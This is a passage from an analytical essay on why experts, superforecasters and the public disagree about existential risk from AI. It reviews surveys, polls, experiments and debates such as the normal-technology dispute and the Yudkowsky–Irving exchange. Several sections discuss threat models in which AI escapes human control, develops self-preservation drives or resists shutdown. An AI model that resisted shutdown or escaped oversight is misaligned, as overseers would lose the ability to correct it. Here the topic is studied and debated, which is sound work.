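Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust what they read, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

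If catastrophes can happen like this, someone who works on surveillance or disinformation is also reducing existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's present harms, and that hers are not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this kind of separation is a mistake.

The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from a terrible global crisis to a collapse that humanity never recovers from. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that they are permanent. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, even the death of 99% of humanity would not have counted as an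 existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, so a person could find every event in the scenario plausible and still give a very low probability of existential catastrophe. The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, so it can't settle how large the risk is.

The simple formula for the timing share also fits the accumulative view poorly, because it assumes that AI below some stated capability can't cause the harm, and people who hold this view think it can. Moving their date for AGI from 2030 to 2080 might hardly change their estimate of the risk, so their timing share would be close to zero. But time still matters to them, because societies become more fragile with each decade of damage. The number of years that people have been using AI widely matters more to them than when AGI arrives.

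### Comparing estimates of a single harm

The adversarial collaboration directly tests whether different harms explain the gap, because it asked both groups about several harms separately, all with a deadline of 2100. The groups gave similar answers about a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, but their estimates for extinction caused deliberately by AI differed by a factor of 600. That question named a single harm, so different harms can't explain the gap where it is largest. The explanation works better for broad questions about things going badly, because the sceptics' answers can then include harms they find much more likely than extinction.

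But the sceptical group was mostly superforecasters. Critics who campaign against discrimination or surveillance may have quite different estimates, and they often decline to put a probability on extinction.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Researchers can test the critics' claim that extinction talk is a distraction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did so, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

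Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated outcomes on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within the next ten years, and how much impact they would have.

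If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The p-value, adjusted because the study tested many hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
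|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
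| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences for immediate harm is negative, a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That is not trivial, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment could rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so if extinction headlines distract readers from immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

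The experiments are less informative about the distraction that critics have in mind. Participants rated the harms soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the real debate has gone on for years. They could also rate every harm highly, because worrying about one didn't limit how much they could worry about another. But newspapers have limited space and governments have limited staff, so discussion of extinction could take up much of both without making any reader less worried about bias. Testing that would require evidence about news coverage, funding and legislation.

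People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. The question about likelihood had a ten-year deadline, which may account for part of the difference in likelihood ratings, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 should give it a low rating. The deadline can't account for the difference in capability ratings, because the question about capability didn't have one.

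Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, although existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps many of them scored both near the top of the scale, which left no room to show that extinction would be thousands of times worse, the difference on which Price's argument depends.

### What the polls asked

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned of human extinction, and several pollsters then asked Americans about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another large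 national poll. According to SmarterArticles, YouGov had asked 1,770 adults a similar question for Yahoo News in October 2025.

Two more polls asked about the present. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, and Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488. The table quotes Pew's wording and gives the other questions as the pollsters or news reports describe them.

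| Poll | Question | Date given | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | None | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | "Someday" | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | None | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
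| CBS News, September 2026 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | None | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | Present | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" | Present | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |

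None of the questions about human survival had a deadline. The majorities are 53% for "likely", 63% for at least a "moderate" risk and 73% for being "concerned", so the proportion who agree is larger when the answer commits them to less. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably call that a moderate risk, and be very concerned about it, without thinking it likely. (The September warnings could also explain why the two later figures are higher.)

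Most people don't find the idea absurd, since a majority answers "likely" to an undated question. In the *Politico* poll, majorities of both candidates' 2024 voters also saw at least a moderate risk, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saying so.

The YouGov poll doesn't show that most people expect a catastrophe soon. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a year could honestly tell YouGov that AI is likely to destroy humanity, because that risk adds up to more than 50% over 700 years. They would put the risk over the next decade at only 1%, about a tenth of Evan Hubinger's figure.

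A "likely" answer also gives little indication of how much that fear matters to people compared with their other fears. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI, at 64%, followed by becoming mentally dependent on it, at 56%. SmarterArticles argues that fear of extinction has had little effect on behaviour. It notes that about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that the organisers called the largest AI safety protest ever. It also notes that AI was not among the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey that March, but this is weak evidence because people can't choose an option that the pollster leaves out.

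Many people who fear for human survival may have a different danger in mind than safety researchers do. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the concerned group thought AI was far more likely to cause extinction deliberately than through human misuse.

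The polls also suggest that many people worry about both present and future harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. If both figures are close to 80%, at least about 60% of adults must hold both views.

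### Questions about the next 20 years

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Because the question set a time period, any differences in their answers can't be due to people thinking of different centuries.

| Answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
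| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall impact but almost exactly as pessimistic about relationships, so their optimism doesn't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The question about overall impact is also a poor measure of concern about extreme risks, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer and sees a 10% chance of extinction might still call the likely impact positive.

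Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Experts and the public agree that AI will hurt elections and personal relationships, but 73% of experts are positive about its effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. 64% of the public expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, while 39% of experts do. The public's fear of job losses seems to be growing, as Gallup (2026) found that more Americans than in past years expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

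Different timelines can't explain that disagreement about jobs, because Stanford HAI also reports that experts expect much faster adoption of AI. If the two groups agreed about what happens when employers adopt it, the experts should be more worried.

The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the public in *The AI expectations gap* is evidence against this view. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and how automation would affect employment, so they disagree mostly about how capable AI will become and how soon. The wider group of experts seems instead to disagree with the public about what employers will do with AI once they have it.

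## The view that they disagree about how AI and society will behave

Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2035, agree on what AGI is, and estimate the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The first gives a 50% chance that AI escapes human control, an 80% chance that governments and companies then react too slowly to stop it, and a 50% chance that nobody can repair the damage, which multiply to a risk of 20%. The second person's answers are 10%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their answers differ by a factor of only four or five at each step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 100, even though they agree on the date, the definition of AGI and the harm they are estimating.

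On this view, concerned and sceptical people disagree about AI risk mostly because they have different expectations of how AI and society will behave. An analyst could attribute whatever the other explanations leave over to "different models", so this view needs evidence of its own. The evidence would have to show that people's beliefs about control, recovery and institutions are correlated, and that these beliefs differ between the two sides even when they agree about dates. The 2023 adversarial collaboration gives the view some support, since both groups expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about how the world usually changes.

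### Tools and agents

The experts in Field's survey rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool that its users can switch off tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

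The table shows average agreement with six of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
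| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The three groups nearly agree about whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They disagree far more about whether people could switch it off anyway, with safety researchers and academics 1.64 points apart. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about who would win if an AI resisted.

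Safety researchers also differ from the others about timing. They are much less likely to call AGI too far away to worry about, and more likely to think that existing methods will lead to it. According to Field, answers to the "too far away" statement correlate strongly with the other beliefs. The survey can't show whether people take the control problem seriously because AGI seems close, or pay attention to signs of progress because they already fear losing control.

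The survey also cannot show why the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety research. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the prediction that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field concludes that researchers should explain such concepts better. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. Learning more may also not raise concern much, since weeks of reading and debate hardly changed the sceptics' estimates in the adversarial collaboration.

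The sample is also small. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many experts may hold beliefs from both clusters.

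### The dispute over normal technology

Two accounts of AI's future published in April 2025 have come to represent the two sides. *AI 2027*, by members of the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as something like a separate species.

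Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI progress continues. In a guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Companies develop a model, they build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious to everyone.

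Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate case about safety. They think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They accept that a reader could agree with them about the economy but not about safety. Someone might expect hospitals to take 30 years to adopt AI fully and still worry that a system inside an AI company could escape next year. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves time to act. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI that hardly anyone uses could do enormous damage.

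AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses. Two are about pace: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that AI progress has strict speed limits. A third is that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and a fourth is that control without alignment is enough. The last two are about whether people should set aside speculative risks and whether they should prepare for dangers that aren't immediate. Only some of this disagreement would go away if both sides expected the same AI in the same year.

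Slow institutions reassure one side because if banks and hospitals take decades to hand decisions over to AI, AI gains power slowly and people have time to notice mistakes. They alarm the other side because legislatures are slow too, so if AI companies move quickly, the rules may come too late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They want alignment to be one defence among many, and think resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, has been neglected most.

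### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future but couldn't find any. That November, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

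They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that the world won't be normal at all if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The term means AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans, and does almost everything faster and cheaper. At the time, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon.

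The two sides agree about what the early arrival of strong AGI would mean and disagree about whether it will happen. This is weaker evidence for the timing view than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor's date follows from their model. They think nobody can create strong AGI just by scaling up systems in a laboratory, because it will need long experience of the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. If it arrived in 2030, they would conclude that their model had failed. The simplest calculation of a timing share assumes that they could adopt the other side's date and keep the rest of their beliefs, which they can't.

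Even if they agreed on the date, the two sides would probably still disagree about how much depends on alignment. *AI 2027* holds that other methods of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so solving alignment becomes essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more trust in the other methods.

The two camps do disagree about some things that are already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that people are adopting AI at unprecedented speed. They pointed out in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They think the rapid early growth in ChatGPT's users mostly shows how many people will try something new. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day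 and sees no sign of what Patel predicts. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has long argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly. Two people can therefore agree about the weaknesses of today's AI and disagree about how long they will last.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has become more of a shared crux. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said it wasn't a crux for them because improving a system's design wouldn't remove the obstacles outside it, though they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

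In another 2026 post, Narayanan explains why automating research tasks need not lead to such a break. He says many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to hand over to AI. That would slow research, but it would also give people regular chances to check what AI is doing. A fully closed loop, in which AI does the research without people, would remove those chances, so he thinks it is a good target for regulation. *AI 2027* also warns about that loop but expects it much sooner.

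### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses language models to find where opposing arguments about AI differ. The arguments come from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, then broke the argument for each one into premises of five types.

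| Type of premise | What it claims | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was true | Cybersecurity mistakes are recoverable, but existential ones are not |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | Making AI more controllable makes it safer |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to AI company |
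| Definitional | A term covers certain things | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science |

People often leave a premise unstated because it seems obvious to them. The models added these premises where the argument needed them, and 76% of the conclusions had at least one added premise.

To study existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the premises that conflicted. They labelled a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any other, and a derivative if settling another disagreement would resolve it.

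The table gives each type's average share of root disagreements for three topics. The figures in brackets give each type's share of all premises, which is roughly what one would expect if people were equally likely to disagree about anything they said.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
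| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative or definitional | 15.2% (22.1%) | 6.9% (18.3%) | 40.1% (29.7%) |

For existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots of the disagreement. Facts account for 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, so the two sides mostly accept each other's facts and draw different conclusions from them. Evaluative disagreements make up 11.1% of the roots, and definitions about 4%.

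That 4% is evidence against the view that people mainly mean different things by advanced AI, but the method could miss some of those cases. If two guests use "AGI" for different systems and neither says so, they will appear to disagree in their forecasts of when it will arrive. Guests left about 40% of definitional premises unstated, so the models often had to guess them.

The evaluative figure isn't purely about morals either. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that fears of extinction from AI aren't testable and so aren't science. His argument concerns what counts as good evidence, which was also a major source of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. The researchers acknowledge that the five types include no separate category for this.

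### Why 25.7% is not a timing share

A forecast can be about what will happen as well as when. For example, Yann LeCun forecasts that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Someone could dispute that without having any view about the date. The 25.7% includes disagreements like this one, so the share about arrival dates could be much smaller.

Disagreements about dates can also appear as disagreements about causal mechanisms. The researchers grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism. On the pessimistic side, 14 arguments from 12 speakers were about a misaligned superintelligence whose goals left no place for humans. Ten arguments from ten speakers relied on one of the main optimistic mechanisms, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is largely a claim about time.

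Each disagreement also counts equally in the percentages, however little it affects the guests' estimates of the risk. Suppose two guests have nine causal disagreements that barely affect their estimates and one disagreement about dates that accounts for nearly the whole gap between them. Dates would be 10% of their root disagreements, but the timing share would be close to 100%. Calculating a timing share from the podcast would require knowing how each guest's estimate would change if they changed their mind about the date, which people rarely say in an interview.

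### How far to trust the language models

DeepSeek and Claude each did every step independently, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This protects against mistakes that only one model makes, but less well against tendencies that all three share.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models had extracted for 30 speakers. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and they found that the models had missed some arguments. In June 2026, they checked a new version for the same speakers and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. However, the students worked from summaries the models had written, so they could have overlooked anything the summaries left out. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, but the percentages depend just as much on how the models later identified and labelled the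 root disagreements.

Many of the podcast's guests work in technology, and their disagreements with people who study discrimination or surveillance might be about different things. The researchers compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, so a single conclusion could appear in dozens of pairs. The shares of causal and forecast disagreements about existential risk remained high after the researchers accounted for this repetition in their uncertainty estimates.

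### Jobs and relationships

Forecasts matter even more in the debate about jobs, where they account for nearly half of the underlying disagreements. Optimists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, as it has after earlier waves of automation. Some pessimists think the pattern will break this time because AI can do mental work too.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Even if they knew exactly when, they would still disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will correct itself without government help. They would also still disagree about values: whether the change is worth the instability, and whether it calls for urgent action if most people end up better off.

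Of the three topics, only relationships had more disagreements over values and definitions than expected. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, argues that talking to AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner has the same value as comfort from a real one, though he doesn't dispute her measurements. The topic has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the excess of such disagreements could be due to chance.

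On jobs and relationships, most of the apparent opponents don't contradict each other. Only 37% of the optimistic and pessimistic pairs about jobs were in direct conflict, and 26% of those about relationships, compared with 82% for existential risk. For example, a person can consistently believe that AI companions help isolated people but will harm many marriages. The idea that people are talking about different harms therefore explains the apparent disagreement about relationships quite well, but it explains the disagreement about extinction badly.

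### LeCun and Yampolskiy: pace and date

The researchers' comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy shows that a disagreement about time can be much more about pace than dates. LeCun argued on the podcast that superintelligence won't arrive in a single event. He said engineers will first build systems about as clever as a cat, add safeguards, and then make them gradually smarter. He compared this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of improvements, without starting from a general theory of safety. He also argued that if some AIs go wrong, people can use good ones against them.

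Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever made to stay free of bugs for a century or more, while the AI kept changing itself and hostile people tried to misuse it. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe as a company can from a security breach.

The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as roots:

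- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AIs can make the failures of bad ones recoverable
- whether the past pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

The other four disagreements, including the one over turbojets and perpetual motion, all derive from the question about gradual progress.

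None of the roots includes a date. LeCun's method would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2060 after a jump that took only a few weeks, because engineers would have no series of weaker systems to practise on. It might work if superintelligence arrived in 2035 after many small steps. Someone who shares his view could therefore bring their forecast forward by 25 years without becoming much more worried, as long as they still expected gradual progress.

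Yampolskiy's argument depends more on the time period. If people have to control AI forever, even a modest yearly chance of failure adds up to near certainty, so his 99.9% estimate for doom would look less extreme if it covered a very long period.

The comparison also shows problems with the labels. LeCun's claim that progress will be gradual and Yampolskiy's claim that AI will keep improving and modifying itself can both be true. *AI 2027*, for example, forecasts continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. LeCun and Yampolskiy may instead disagree about whether safety work can keep up, which is as much a causal question as a forecast. The other two roots rely on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, but the models labelled one causal and the other factual. Someone could reasonably treat them as one disagreement, so small differences between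 the percentages don't mean much.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each main claim about imminent superintelligence predicts the direction of a change as well as its speed and scale. For example, people can agree that AI will help build better AI but disagree about whether this will make progress a little faster or a hundred times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the direction, since they think AI could eventually automate most mental work.

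### Kokotajlo and Erdil: what would produce an early date

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed superintelligence with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel, who hosted the conversation, had expected more disagreement than he found. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%.

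Erdil traced this to a disagreement about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research on a roughly fixed stock of computing hardware. Better AIs would use the hardware more efficiently, which would help them build still better AIs, and this loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil didn't think there was enough evidence to be confident that the loop would produce that much progress. Kokotajlo thought that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

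By the root test from *Why They Disagree*, their disagreement about dates mostly comes from other disagreements. If they settled how far AI can improve itself without more hardware, they would probably agree much more closely about the chance of superintelligence before 2029. But if someone asked them how likely superintelligence is to arrive by various dates, and used the answers to calculate how much of their disagreement is about timing, this same disagreement would count as timing. The view that they disagree about timing therefore overlaps with the view that they have different models of AI, and adding up the evidence for each would count some of it twice.

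Another crux Patel mentions is how future AIs would treat people once the AIs greatly outnumber and outthink them. Part of the question is how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. This concerns conditional risk, and agreeing about 2029 wouldn't settle it.

The share of the disagreement due to timing depends heavily on the answer, as these invented numbers show. Suppose Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and would carry a 60% risk of catastrophe if it did, so his overall estimate is 30%. Suppose Erdil puts the chance of arrival at 20%. If he puts the conditional risk at 40%, his overall estimate is 8%, and timing accounts for 69% of the disagreement on the logarithmic measure. If he puts the conditional risk at 10%, his overall estimate is 2%, and timing accounts for 34%, even though they disagree about dates by the same amount.

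Their longer-range dates are harder to compare because they may refer to different milestones. Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### Yudkowsky and Irving: the difficulty of alignment

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, debated the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving at a conference. They began by taking turns stating a belief the other might reject, and showed how much they disagreed by holding a hand near the floor or high in the air (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

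Yudkowsky opened by claiming that neither current human institutions nor any that closely resemble them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about society, because it leaves open whether much better institutions could succeed.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Yudkowsky also has short timelines. In the position paper *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, say that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like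 present methods.

Different dates are therefore unlikely to explain why the two men disagree so strongly about alignment. Different harms can't explain it either, since both are talking about everyone dying. They could mean somewhat different things by aligning a superintelligence, but the simplest explanation is that they disagree about how hard that is.

Irving says that his 50% isn't meant to be precise and that it reflects unresolved, fundamental debates about AI. The difficulty of alignment is presumably one of them. If he came to agree with Yudkowsky about it, his estimate could rise well above 50% without any change in his dates. But it couldn't much more than double, because no probability can exceed 100%. So two very worried people can disagree completely about alignment, and the ratio between their estimates can still be much smaller than the ratio between those of the concerned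 and sceptical groups in 2023.

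## Forecasts that assume advanced AI has arrived

When people expect advanced AI at different dates, researchers can ask them all to assume the same date. Suppose one person puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 30% and another puts it at 1%. A researcher then asks both to assume that AI able to do all scientific research arrives in 2035. If they now answer 35% and 30%, they mostly disagreed about whether or when such AI would arrive. If they answer 35% and 2%, they mostly disagree about something else.

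A forecast that assumes advanced AI has arrived is the most direct test of the timing view, because it doesn't depend on a formula. The question has to specify the AI's arrival date as well as its capability, since two people who assume only that it arrives "by 2100" may picture 2035 and 2090.

Superforecasters are more worried about AI when they assume that AGI arrives. In the 2022 tournament, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption. The superforecasters in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's whole argument by 2070. The assumption doesn't explain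 the whole rise, because the deadline is also 130 years later.

### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a small pilot study that asked two linked questions. If AI matches top human researchers at AI research by 2027, will AI progress become at least three times faster? And if progress does speed up that much, will society change in extreme ways? The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people whom METR calls experts in forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning.

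METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two.

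The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming various results from tests of AI's research ability. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

Experts and superforecasters in the pilot both thought they would learn little if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

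The second step produced a much larger disagreement. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, so the experts' median was at least 36 times as high. The experts thought a threefold acceleration only 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Even if nothing else could cause the extreme events, the disagreement about acceleration would explain at most about a quarter of the gap in their forecasts of those events on the logarithmic measure.

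Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR says the relative increases were similar, which leaves the ratio between the groups about the same but widens the gap in percentage points. For example, if both groups' estimates tripled, 0.4% and 20% would become 1.2% and 60%.

But the two groups may not have assumed the same thing. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention. Asking everyone to assume AGI itself would have separated these two disagreements.

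With only 18 participants, and some forecasts differing by several orders of magnitude, one or two people could shift a median a long way. METR calls the results "suggestive".

### Economists and rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts in a larger study. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours. They invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, about one in forty of whom are in the final sample.

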